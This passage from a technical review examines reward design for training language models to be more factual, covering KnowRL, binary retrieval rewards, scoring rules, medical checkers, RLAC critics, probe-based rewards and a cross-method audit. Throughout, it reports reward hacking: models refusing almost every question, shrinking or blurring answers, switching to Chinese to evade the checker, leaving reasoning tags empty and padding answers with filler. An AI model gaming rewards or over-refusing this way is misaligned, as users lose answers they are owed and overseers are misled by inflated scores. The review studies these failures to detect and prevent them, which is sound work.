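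The reward scheme caused this more than the fact check did. The model answered 80.7% of the questions incorrectly when it was rewarded for format and supported reasoning but not for the final answer, compared with 74.0% when it was rewarded for format alone and 60.7% when it was rewarded for format and the final answer. When Ren and colleagues changed the refusal reward from 1 to −1, refusals rose at first, then dropped as the model learned to guess.

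### How KnowRL collapsed in reproduction

When Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce KnowRL, the model ended up refusing almost every training question in four runs, with refusal rates of 97% to 100% over the last fifth of each run. These runs either used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper, or skipped the supervised "cold start" stage before reinforcement learning. In a run with that stage and the paper's settings, the model refused only 0.2% of the time.

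They also found a formatting error that removed the opening reasoning tag, which cut the facts extracted per response from 11.8 to 5.3. Fixing the error did not prevent the collapse. Once nearly every response is a refusal, GRPO has almost no differences in reward to learn from, so the policy is likely to keep refusing.

The model that Ren and colleagues released behaves much like the collapsed runs on SimpleQA. The metric counts only attempted questions. On 500 questions, the released model scored 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the starting model, which is in line with the improvement in the original work. But the starting model refused 10.2% of the questions and got 9 of the other 449 right, while the released model refused 93.0% and got 2 of the other 35 right. One more correct answer among those 35 would have raised its score to 8.6%.

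If the released model had refused questions at random, it would have kept about 0.7 right answers on average, out of the starting model's nine. It kept two, which is too few to show that it selectively answers the questions it can get right.

The reward's correctness term averages about −0.74 per question for the starting model and 0.87 for the released one, so training succeeded by the reward's standard. Refusing every question would score even higher, at 1. A model that is right 2% of the time is far below the two-thirds threshold, so the reward teaches it to refuse almost all questions this hard. The training questions therefore need to include plenty that the model can answer.

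A low threshold can also produce many refusals when the questions are hard enough. When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with the 10% threshold, its wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its right answers fell from 2.7% to 1.8%. On the easier TriviaQA, wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. In another model's run, errors dropped quickly in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose mostly after that. Stopping a run early may therefore produce a model that has learned little besides refusing.

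### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues use the same method, called binary retrieval-augmented reward, for short and long answers. A language model compares the whole response with retrieved web passages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real user requests. In biographies and descriptions of other subjects, the share of wrong claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, which the paper reports as a 39.3% relative reduction. On PopQA, which asks about well-known and obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% of questions to 26.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they fell from 50.0% to 28.3%. The paper's abstract reports "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on these two tests, but those figures are percentage-point drops. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

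After training, the model declined 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Its accuracy on the PopQA questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. But its correct answers fell from about 20% of all PopQA questions to 18%, so it declined some questions it would have answered correctly. When the instructions required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so the model had kept its knowledge.

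The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares general-purpose answers, fell only slightly, from 54.7% to 53.9%. For a model trained on VeriScore's continuous score, the win rate dropped to 42.2%, and the examples show it writing general, superficially true text.

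#### Does the rule favor vague answers?

The rule itself does not prevent hedging, vagueness or refusals. Under the verifier's instructions, leaving information out is not an error, so "Marlow was born in the nineteenth century" earns the same reward as giving her exact date of birth, with less risk of being wrong.

But the reward only requires that no claim be contradicted, which is much easier to satisfy than requiring every claim to be supported. In the figures from Song and colleagues, 3% of claims are contradicted and 55% are supported. If claims are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 54% chance of containing no contradicted claims, while its chance of being fully supported is practically zero. The lenient rule lets answers include more detail, though some of that detail will be invented claims that the search results didn't happen to contradict.

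Wang, Yang and colleagues used the stricter rule for long answers, with no KL penalty. An answer earns 1 only if the evidence supports all its claims, and it loses up to 0.2 for giving little information and up to 0.2 for formatting errors. Their claim check doesn't require support for disclaimers, so a refusal with no formatting errors would earn at least 0.8. A detailed answer would need a more than 80% chance of being entirely right to beat that.

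The paper's Qwen3-4B model learned to refuse about 30% of biography requests. The table shows the number of claims per answer and the number of correct claims, which is calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

| Benchmark | Claims before | Claims after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 |

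On biographies, where the starting model was mostly wrong, the training removed errors and added correct claims. On the other two, most claims were already correct, but the model dropped many of them. Wang, Yang and colleagues call the overly brief answers reward hacking and tried two remedies. Rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the starting model's did not increase the number of claims. Rewarding the number of claims did increase it, but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

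Chen, Asai and colleagues rely on the KL penalty instead. When the penalty's weight $\beta$ was 0.001, the model wrote short, uninformative answers and its AlpacaEval score fell, but at 0.003 its answers stayed informative. The right value probably varies, since the paper also lists 0.001 as the setting for its 8B model.

Under the ideal-policy formula, even with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.003$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of a passing answer over a failing one by $e^{333}$, so an ideal policy would stop giving failing answers. Answers with equal rewards keep their starting odds relative to each other, so correct, vague answers don't become more likely relative to correct, detailed ones. If the starting model seldom writes vaguely, its passing answers will mostly be detailed too. But on a subject where nearly all its detailed answers contain an error, the probability shifts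 to short answers, vague answers and refusals.

In practice, training stops well short of that ideal. Chen, Asai and colleagues also ended a run if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which guards against the worst outcomes. When they used the share of claims without a contradiction as the reward, the model produced true but less relevant statements. When they used a score from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles. Judging the whole answer with no partial credit seems to matter, because adding true statements then can't make up for an error.

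The evidence on informativeness is incomplete because a count of correct claims doesn't change when "1893" becomes "the 1890s". The steady AlpacaEval score suggests that answers did not become vaguer in this way on a large scale, but a direct comparison of dates, names and numbers before and after training would show whether they did.

### Why an honest "probably" is worth paying for

Suppose a reader thinks the Harwick ferry is equally likely to run or not run on Sundays. If a model says it "probably" runs, and is right 80% of the time when it says "probably", the reader's uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. That gain is modest, but it is enough for the reader to decide whether to phone ahead. If the same model just said "yes", it would mislead the reader one time in five without warning.

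The word "probably" is useful only if the model also makes statements without it. If the model adds it to everything, including facts it reliably gets right, readers can't tell which claims are uncertain. A reward should therefore favor hedges that match how often the model is right, which can't be measured from a single answer.

### Paying for both truth and information

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) score truth and informativeness separately. "I have no comment" counts as true, because it asserts nothing false, but uninformative. Separate scores make empty answers easy to spot in an evaluation, but combining them into one reward can encourage guessing. If each score is 0 or 1, their product is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a refusal. Their sum is 2 for a right answer and 1 for either of the others. In both cases a guess never scores lower than a refusal,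 so to discourage guessing, the reward has to score wrong answers below refusals.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks share this fault. These benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outranks one that abstains when uncertain. The paper proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the question, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. By the formula above, answering raises the expected score exactly when $p > t$. At a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

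Putting the target in the prompt also lets one model serve both a quiz player and a pharmacist. It may be necessary for refusals to work. Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they tested the model without the instruction, it recognized none of the unanswerable questions.

#### Credit for less specific answers

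When a model can give the right decade but not the right day, refusing to answer withholds useful information. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) grades answers against a list of correct answers ordered from specific to coarse, and gives less credit for informativeness when the match is coarser. Suppose a reward gives 1 for Marlow's exact birthday, 0.9 for the month and year, 0.8 for the year, 0.4 for the decade and 0 for the century. With the chances of being correct from the earlier example (0.40, 0.50, 0.70, 0.92 and 0.99), the expected rewards are 0.40, 0.45, 0.56, 0.37 and 0, so the model does best by giving the year.

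The credit given for each level of detail determines which answer wins, so it should reflect what readers need. A coarser answer wins whenever its credit times its chance of being right is greater than the same product for the finer answer. Giving the year therefore beats giving the exact day if the year earns more than 0.57 times the credit for the day.

Conformal methods set a target for reliability instead of a price for detail. Mohri and Hashimoto's method deletes uncertain claims until an answer reaches the target, and the same idea works for retreating to coarser ones:

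1. For each of $n$ test questions, list the model's answers from specific to coarse, ending with an empty claim that is always true, along with the model's confidence in each.
2. Find the lowest confidence threshold from which the most specific answer that clears it is right, and remains right at every higher threshold.
3. Sort these $n$ thresholds and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate the developer will accept.

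With 99 questions and $\alpha = 0.1$, that is the 90th. On new questions of the same kind, the most specific answer that clears this threshold will be right at least 90% of the time on average. The method works because each answer entails the coarser ones, so a right answer stays right when it is made less specific. If the model's confidences are accurate, it would give Marlow's decade at a target near 90% and her year at a target near 70%.

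A fixed target removes the incentive to make an answer even less specific once it is safe enough. However, the guarantee is an average over questions, so it can hold even if answers about obscure people often fail. It also applies only to the model the developer calibrated. Training changes the model, so the developer must recompute the thresholds during training.

#### Scoring stated confidence

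A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating its real confidence. The best-known example is the Brier score, which gives a reward of $1-(q-y)^2$, where $q$ is the model's stated confidence and $y$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the model gives a year of birth and has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, compared with 0.75 for stating 50% and 0.70 for stating 100%.

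This makes hedges honest but doesn't make claims informative. "Marlow was a person", stated with full confidence, earns a perfect 1. A developer can fix that by measuring how much the model improves on what the reader already believed. If the reader gave the claim a probability $b$, the score in bits is

$$\log_2 \frac{q}{b} \ \text{ if the claim is true}, \qquad \log_2 \frac{1-q}{1-b} \ \text{ if it is false}.$$

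This rule is also proper, and it gives no reward for restating what the reader already believes. The table shows the rule applied to Marlow's birth, for a reader who knows only the century.

| Claim | Reader's probability | Chance of being right | Average score, honest confidence | Average score, stating 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 1893 | 0.00003 | 0.40 | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| March 1893 | 0.0008 | 0.50 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
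| 1893 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| the 1890s | 0.1 | 0.92 | 2.7 | 2.5 |

The exact date with a stated 40% chance of being right now scores highest, above both a refusal and the safe "1890s". False certainty lowers the score in every row, most of all for the exact date.

Using such a rule in training requires changes to the pipeline. The model must state its confidence as a number or choose from a fixed set of phrases with agreed meanings. The claim extractor must return the unhedged claim and the confidence separately, because checking "probably 1893" as a single claim would again require deciding what "probably" requires. The developer also needs an estimate of $b$, which the surprise weights in CORE could supply. Stated confidence needs an upper limit, since a false claim stated with complete certainty would otherwise score minus infinity.

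The biggest problem is how the reward labels claims. If it treats every unsupported claim as false, the model learns to predict whether the checker's search will find support. It will then express doubt about obscure facts it reliably gets right and confidence about well-documented ones. Leaving inconclusive claims unscored avoids this, but then a model can escape the penalty by inventing details that nobody has written about. A developer can limit both problems by training stated confidence on questions with known answers and using the search-based check for the rest of the text.

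## Choosing the checker and watching it during training

Developers choosing a checker usually start with its accuracy on a labeled test. But the test pairs may look nothing like the policy's text, and they stay the same while training changes that text. Two checkers with equal accuracy can also make opposite mistakes, as Godbole and Jia found with GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck.

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with four different checkers. They argue that a checker's verdicts on the policy's own answers matter more than its test accuracy.

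### One medical agent, four checkers

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained with GRPO to answer medical questions. It could search a collection of medical texts and send a draft to the checker before giving its final answer. The checker split the answer into claims and labeled each one as entailed by the retrieved passages, neutral or contradicted. Only the checker varied:

- **Log-probability:** Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model, scores the three labels by the probability it gives each one.
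- **Classifier:** PubMedBERT, a network of 110 million parameters, predicts the label after training on MedNLI.
- **Hybrid:** GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims and Meditron scores them.
- **GPT-4o-mini:** One model splits and judges, with a prompt that discourages neutral verdicts.

The reward combines a base score with the verdicts on the answer's $K$ claims:

$$R = r_{\text{base}}\,(1 + \phi) + P, \qquad \phi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k\,p_k.$$

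Here $p_k$ is the checker's confidence, and $s_k$ is 1 for an entailed claim, 0 for a neutral one and −1.5 for a contradicted one. $P$ is a penalty for formatting faults. The base score weights an exact match with the reference answer at 0.58, word overlap with it at 0.25, and a length score that reaches its maximum at 80 characters at 0.17.

Ji and colleagues multiply the two parts so that support can't make up for a wrong answer. The length score weakens this protection. Long free-text answers almost never match the reference exactly, and word overlap averaged only about 0.2. An 80-character answer that shares no words with the reference still has a base score of 0.17, which full support doubles to 0.33. A short, useless sentence can therefore outscore a better answer with an overlap of 0.3 and only neutral claims, which gets 0.24.

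The table gives results on 1,479 test questions. BERTScore measures how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer, here written by a physician.

| Checker used in training | Supported claims | BERTScore | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |
| Log-probability | 0% | 0.599 | 0.197 |
| Classifier | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
| Hybrid | 75.8% | 0.565 | 0.186 |
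| GPT-4o-mini | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |

### When nearly every verdict is neutral

The log-probability checker labeled 97% to 99% of claims neutral, whatever the evidence. Neutral claims add nothing to $\phi$, so the reward was almost the same as the base score. Ji and colleagues call this signal collapse. A distilled version of the same medical model had reached 81.2% accuracy on NLI in earlier work, close to the classifier's 84.1% on MedNLI, so a developer looking at accuracy would have had little warning. The argument would be stronger if the paper had tested all four checkers on one labeled set.

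The largest cause was that the software cut the retrieved evidence to 256 tokens, which left one or two sentences of each passage. Suppose it had cut the Harwick news item after its first sentence, about the closure and the cracked cables. A checker should then label both "repairs will take six weeks" and "repairs will take six months" as neutral, and the policy can't learn which is right. When Ji and colleagues raised the limit to 768 tokens, the share of supported claims rose from 0% to 35.7%. Better claim splitting added less than two points. Replacing Meditron with GPT-4o-mini as the judge raised the share to between 65.6% and 77.5%.

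They conclude that the collapse is specific to log-probability scoring, since the classifier never collapsed. That conclusion seems too strong, because the hybrid checker uses the same scoring and still rated 75.8% of claims as supported. A more cautious reading is that this kind of scoring is fragile when evidence is short or a claim contains several statements.

The quality score of the model trained with the collapsed checker still rose from 0.538 to 0.599. GPT-4o-mini judged 80.1% of the claims in its answers to be supported, although the training checker had recognized none of them. Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the checking loop, which made the model produce complete, readable answers more often. So a rising quality score doesn't prove that the checker is contributing.

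It also gives context for the 86.1%, since training directly on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts raised the score measured by GPT-4o-mini by only six points over a run in which the verdicts had almost no effect.

### A chain of exploits

With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, average answer length fell from 394 characters to 130. When asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the model answered, "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker found one claim and accepted it. As with factual precision, dropping the least certain claims raises $\phi$, and the length score does not reward writing more than 80 characters.

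Ji and colleagues then tried to repair the behavior one fault at a time:

| Change to the setup | What the model did next |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini checker alone | Answers shrank to 130 characters |
| Penalty for answers under 50 characters or without answer tags | Length recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples made no search |
| Bonus of 0.1 for searching | 96.6% of samples searched, but length fell to 141 characters |
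| Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by question difficulty | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese |
| Instruction to respond in English | Chinese answers disappeared |

The Chinese answers probably avoided contradictions because the checker's prompt was written for English. They would share almost no words with an English reference, but word overlap counted for so little that losing it lowered the base score by only about 0.05.

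After all these repairs, the model had a BERTScore of 0.601, about the same as the classifier's 0.600. Ji and colleagues advise designing the parts of a reward together instead of adding them one by one.

The later exploits were developing even without repairs to the earlier ones, so the repairs may only have made them easier to notice, not caused them. In a training run without any repairs, the checker's reward leveled off around step 50, answers got shorter around step 60, searches declined around step 110, and non-English text appeared around step 140.

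### Does a milder checker train a better model?

The training curves from the classifier's run showed none of these changes, and Ji and colleagues conclude that a moderate signal trains better than a strong one. They have good evidence for the exploits but weak evidence for this conclusion.

They ran each setting once and describe the 0.009 gap in BERTScore as within plausible noise. Their control runs suggest that the noise is larger than the gap. One run set the weight of $\phi$ to zero and scored 0.576. Another used the collapsed checker under similar conditions and scored 0.605. Verdicts had little or no effect on the reward in either run, yet the scores differ by 0.029.

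The ranking also depends on the weight. The classifier is slightly ahead at the standard weight of 1, but GPT-4o-mini leads by 0.547 to 0.531 at 0.5 and by 0.584 to 0.545 at 2. Run lengths varied from 93 to 377 steps. The unrepaired GPT-4o-mini run was the longest, which gave that policy more time to find exploits.

The gap in support is hard to interpret too. The paper describes GPT-4o-mini as the judge for all support rates in one passage, but presents the 54.0% as the classifier's own verdicts in another. If the 54.0% came from the classifier, the two rates come from different judges and can't show which model's answers had better support.

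There is no support rate to aim for. The same classifier marked 54.0% of claims as supported when used to train Qwen2.5-7B and 85.3% when used to train Qwen3-4B, which kept its answer format and showed no sign of the final collapse. On Llama-3.1-8B, only half the answers had valid tags after training with the GPT-4o-mini checker, and the collapsed checker produced the highest BERTScore of the four. A checker's signal therefore has to be measured with the policy it will be used to train.

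The classifier may have encouraged the model to game the reward with vaguer answers. It was trained on MedNLI, in which physicians often used hedges and generic terms when writing entailed sentences. Ji and colleagues tracked length, searches, language and reward, none of which would show whether answers had become vaguer.

Before training, a developer can run each candidate checker on a few hundred of the starting model's answers, using the same retriever, claim splitter and length limits as the real run. A person should label some of those claims. This trial run catches pipeline faults that offline stress tests on clean pairs would miss. It also shows whether answers to the same question get different scores, which GRPO needs. Suppose each group has 16 answers with three claims each, and verdicts are independent. If 99% of verdicts are neutral, 62% of the groups contain only neutral verdicts.

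### What to record during training

A single average reward would have hidden most of the failures described so far. The table lists measurements that would have revealed them.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of each verdict | One label takes over | Over 97% neutral with the log-probability checker |
| Spread of checker scores within a group | Close to zero | Near-universal refusals when Amatya and colleagues reproduced KnowRL |
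| Answer length | Sudden fall or steady growth | 394 to 130 characters with GPT-4o-mini |
| Claims per answer | Falls while precision rises | 22.6 to 14.7 on LongFact in Wang, Yang and colleagues' training |
| Copying from the source | Rises with the reward | 38.8% to 72.8% of words in Pham and colleagues' GRPO run |
| Search calls | Fall towards zero | 98% of samples without a search |
| Language | Differs from the question's | 64.4% of answers in Chinese |
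| Score from a second checker | Stalls or falls while the reward rises | Criteria that only the training verifier accepted in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs |

The developer should first measure these numbers on the starting model, using a fixed set of prompts, to get a baseline. Most take almost no compute, so the developer can log them at every step. In Ji and colleagues' run, answers shortened only about ten steps after the reward leveled off, which suggests why logging every step matters. When the reward stops rising near its maximum, it is a good time to pause and read some answers.

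Averages over all prompts can hide a failure on one group of prompts. The classifier-trained model searched about once per question on the main test sets, but never on MEDIQA, a separate set of 85 questions. A measurement can also improve for a bad reason, as the copying measurement did in Pham and colleagues' Llama run.

Each new reward term should be logged separately. Fan and colleagues gave their policies a format reward for writing reasoning between two tags, and a small Llama model learned to earn this reward with effectively nothing between the tags. The researchers then required at least 30 characters, including a letter, but a policy could presumably meet that requirement with filler.

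The second checker should be of a different kind from the first, and its scores should never enter the reward. It can run on a random sample of answers. A sample of 200 estimates the pass rate to within about seven percentage points, which is enough to notice a large divergence between the two checkers.

Fan and colleagues' word counts from Wikipedia could serve as a second signal that takes very little compute. They had people check 700 sentences from training. Only 24% were correct when the words for the subject and object never appeared near each other in Wikipedia, but 81% were correct when they appeared near each other at least 20 times. The count ignores how the subject and object are related, so it can't catch a sentence that says an actor directed a film they only appeared in.

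A second checker doesn't help detect text that is true but empty. To catch it, somebody has to log a measure of content, such as the share of claims that CORE's filter removes, and read a few answers at each checkpoint.

### A critic that trains along with the policy

If the checker stays fixed, the policy can learn to exploit its weaknesses over the whole training run. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model, the critic, to keep finding new errors as the policy changes.

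For biographies, training works as follows:

1. The policy writes ten biographies of the same person.
2. The critic reads each one, picks the sentence with the clearest error, and states the false claim in at most eight words.
3. A validator uses an entailment check to confirm that the sentence really makes this claim, so the critic can't invent one.
4. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia with FActScore's method.
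5. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise the policy earns 1 and the critic 0.

Both models then learn through DPO, from pairs of successful and unsuccessful outputs. In symbols, the policy $\pi$ and the critic $\pi_c$ play

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, y, c)\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 if the claim $c$ that the critic picks from answer $y$ is correct. A perfect critic would find an error whenever one existed, so the policy would earn 1 only for a fully correct answer. The method thus approximates a whole-text check while verifying only a few claims per answer.

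The critic appears to improve with training. Before training, it objected to the claim that Amina Wadud was a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it objected to the claim that she had led a Friday prayer in a major American mosque, because the event took place in a church hall.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B with eight-sentence biographies. FactTune-FS, the method from *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, checks every claim.

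| Training | Correct claims | Incorrect claims | Precision | Claims verified in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 | – |
| FactTune-FS | 20.7 | 6.0 | 0.775 | 341,657 |
| RLAC | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 | 48,000 |
| RLAC with an untrained critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 | not reported |

Over three runs, precision averaged 0.831 for RLAC and 0.793 for FactTune-FS, with standard deviations of about 0.016. With an untrained critic (last row), the policy reached the highest precision in the table by stating fewer facts, including fewer correct ones, so choosing by precision alone would have favored the wrong model. The share of this critic's objections that were wrong rose to about 0.81, compared with about 0.6 for the trained critic, because the policy had learned to avoid what the untrained critic looked for.

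The validator still has to be reliable. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision fell to 0.607, slightly below the starting model's.

#### Would empty text pass?

Padding gains little, because the errors in a padded biography remain and the critic needs to find only one.

However, vague text would pass, because the critic's only instruction is to find a factual error. A biography with eight sentences that are true of almost anyone would contain none. Requiring exactly four or eight sentences limits how short an answer can get, but each sentence can still contain little information. In the table, the total number of claims fell from 31.7 to 26.4 while the number of correct ones rose, but these counts can't show whether the correct claims became more general.

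If the number of sentences isn't fixed, a reward that depends on the worst claim could also shorten answers. Fan and colleagues saw this when they scored each sentence by its least supported subject and object instead of the first pair their extractor found. Answers shrank from about 150 tokens to between 35 and 46, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 62.2% to 57.3%. Their signal and task differ from those in RLAC, but the incentive to write less is similar because each extra claim could fail.

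One possible remedy, which Wu and colleagues did not try, is to let the critic win by naming either a false claim or an obvious one. The validator would then need a way to identify obvious claims, such as CORE's list of statements that are true of nearly everyone.

### Rewards read from a model's internal features

A language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, often carry information about whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is wrong. A probe is a small classifier that extracts this information. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) uses probes as the reward for training Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model.

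The probes' training data came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which extracted about 5 million claims from Gemma's long answers and checked them with web search. It found 65.5% of the claims supported and 22.9% unsupported, and had too little information about the rest. One probe locates claims in an answer, and another estimates whether each is false. Two more evaluate attempts to repair a false claim.

When a probe flags a claim, the policy sees the claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. A probe then estimates whether the correction or retraction succeeded. The reward applies to these repairs, not to the answer itself. During training, the probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy can influence its score only through the text it writes, not by changing its internal activations.

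Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer false claims than in the original model's answers, but that figure describes the full system. It includes the probes running while the model answers, with the best of 32 attempted repairs inserted into the text. The reduction has three parts:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer errors in the first place.
- 13 points came from repairs that resolved an error.
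- 35 points came from the effect of inserted repairs on the text that followed them.

When the repairs weren't inserted into the answer, the reduction was 31%, about the same as for the untrained model with probes and inserted repairs. A developer who deploys only the trained model should expect a reduction closer to 10%.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps with probes cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000.

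#### Retracting true claims

Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, and the policy learned to retract first. At step 60 it properly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probe had correctly flagged, up from 13%, but it corrected under 3%. Prasad and colleagues had expected this imbalance, so they capped the reward for retractions and used a penalty that grew whenever more than 40% of the repairs were retractions. By the end of training, with the best of 32 attempts, the policy corrected about 23% and retracted about 32%.

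They did not fix another flaw in the reward, which always gave zero for maintaining a claim, even when the claim was true and the probe had flagged it by mistake. The model stood by 29% to 44% of such claims before training and almost none afterwards. There was only about one false alarm per answer, and the overall reduction already accounts for the harm, but someone who copies this design should reward the model for defending a correct statement.

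#### How the design treats vague text

Two checks make it harder for a vague correction to earn a high reward. The frozen Gemma model also acts as a judge and gives no reward unless the correction identifies the error and supplies a specific replacement. Under a stricter check, if the replacement is less detailed than the original claim, the reward can't exceed 0.65, compared with 0.95 for a fully specific correction. For example, if the model being trained wrote that Marlow was born on 14 March 1893 and corrects this to "the 1890s", the correction is true, but its reward should be capped at 0.65.

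The model has little incentive to make its main answer empty because the reward doesn't score that answer. An answer full of obvious claims would trigger no repairs and so get no reward. Consistent with this, answers averaged 63.6 checkable claims before training and 63.4 after. These claims are mostly names, dates, numbers and other specific assertions, so a drift into generalities would probably have lowered the count. Gemini also compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9%.

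The protection comes from where Prasad and colleagues apply the reward. A developer could easily lose it by using the probe that detects false claims to score whole answers directly, because obvious claims would then score as well as they do with an entailment checker.

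## Judging whether the trained model is more factual

A developer can audit a finished model by having a claim-by-claim checker score its answers before and after training. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues did this for five published training methods and found that choices about how to score the answers often changed the scores more than the training did.

### Five methods on one base model

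Two of the methods train on stored answers. FLAME marks answers with a higher FActScore as preferred, and FactAlign labels whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. The other three use reinforcement learning: KnowRL, the method of Chen and colleagues (which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO), and FAITH. *FAITH*, by Dong, Wu and colleagues, uses a separate estimator to predict the model's state of knowledge and adds a description of that state to the prompt.

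The five papers share no base model or test set, so their published gains can't be compared. Amatya and colleagues first repeated each method in its original setup and couldn't fully reproduce any of the published results. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with FLAME had a biography FActScore of 54.2, above the published 47.9, but it won only 37.7% of general comparisons with a conventionally trained model, below the published 51.2%. The released FactAlign model beat its starting model by 2.7 points of F1@100, while a version the team retrained without the general-purpose part of the data lost 2.6 points. FAITH's reinforcement learning stage added 0.33 points of precision, compared with 1.20 in the original paper.

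They then trained all five on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original ones unchanged. They tested the results on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, all 817 from TruthfulQA, 495 requests for biographies, and 253 general requests for facts. GPT-4o graded the short answers and VeriScore checked the long ones. To see whether a difference in the long answers could be chance, they resampled the prompts 10,000 times and recomputed the difference each time. They also required stronger evidence because they made many comparisons.

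On biographies, the untrained model made 27.6 claims per answer, 12.0 of them supported, and its precision averaged 0.351. FLAME, FactAlign and FactGRPO scored between 0.338 and 0.343. KnowRL was significantly worse at 0.281, and FAITH scored highest at 0.374. On the general requests, the untrained model scored 0.618 and the four methods that still wrote full answers scored between 0.582 and 0.624, with no significant differences.

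On TruthfulQA, three methods stayed within two points of the untrained model's 41.6% accuracy, while FactGRPO fell to 23.1% and FAITH to 17.0%. Only two improvements in the whole comparison were significant, both on biographies after removing irrelevant claims. FAITH improved precision, and FactGRPO raised F1@20 from the untrained model's 0.325 to 0.342.

### High precision from almost no text

After FAITH training, biographies contained an average of 0.6 claims, of which 0.4 were supported. FAITH's first training stage uses short reference answers as targets, which cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. Long answers are still a fair test because Dong and colleagues present FAITH as a general method for factuality.

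FAITH is also the model whose precision rose from 0.10 to 0.78 when Amatya and colleagues left out answers without claims. The ratio of the two scores implies that only about 13% of its answers to the general requests, or 32 of 248, contained any claim. The score of 0.10 is low mostly because so few answers contained claims, and 0.78 is the precision of those few. A report should include both scores and the number of answers without claims.

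Refusals distort scores on short questions in a similar way. On SimpleQA, FLAME was right on 21.5% of the questions it attempted, compared with 18.1% for the untrained model. But it declined more questions and got 32 of the 1,000 right, two fewer than the untrained model.

### Filler before and after training

VeriScore does not test relevance, so Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the request. Each method that wrote full answers included filler claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on general requests. On general requests, FactGRPO had the highest precision before filtering but scored lower than the untrained model afterwards (0.471 versus 0.491), although this gap was not significant.

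FactGRPO's reward rises with the number of filler claims in an answer. When asked for a biography of a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple instead and earned 0.84 from the factual part of the reward. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it described the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. These answers come from a first run that left out the relevance term. Including that term could not have offset these scores, because it is worth at most 0.1.

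This is good evidence that a model could exploit the reward, but weaker evidence that this one learned to. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the lowest rate among the methods that wrote full answers. The untrained model also lost about 7 points of precision to the relevance filter, so much of the filler was there before training. On the general requests, filler rose from 4.0 of 29.4 claims per answer to 4.4 of 25.4, which hints at a change. An auditor who measured filler only after training would have attributed nearly all of it to the reward.

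VeriScore also gave credit for text that adds no information. It counted bare song titles as supported claims, and it counted "community leader" twice for one person because one version of the claim had a grammatical error.

### The choice of K, evidence and judge

Song and colleagues base the $K$ in F1@K on the median claim count of the models being compared, so adding a model can change every other model's score.

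Amatya and colleagues measured this effect by rescoring the same biographies with different values of $K$. When they scored one model alone, $K$ was 29 and the untrained model's F1 was 0.331. In a group of twelve models that included five versions of FAITH, the very short answers lowered $K$ to 5, and the untrained model's F1 rose to 0.442. That increase is several times the gap between the untrained model and FactGRPO.

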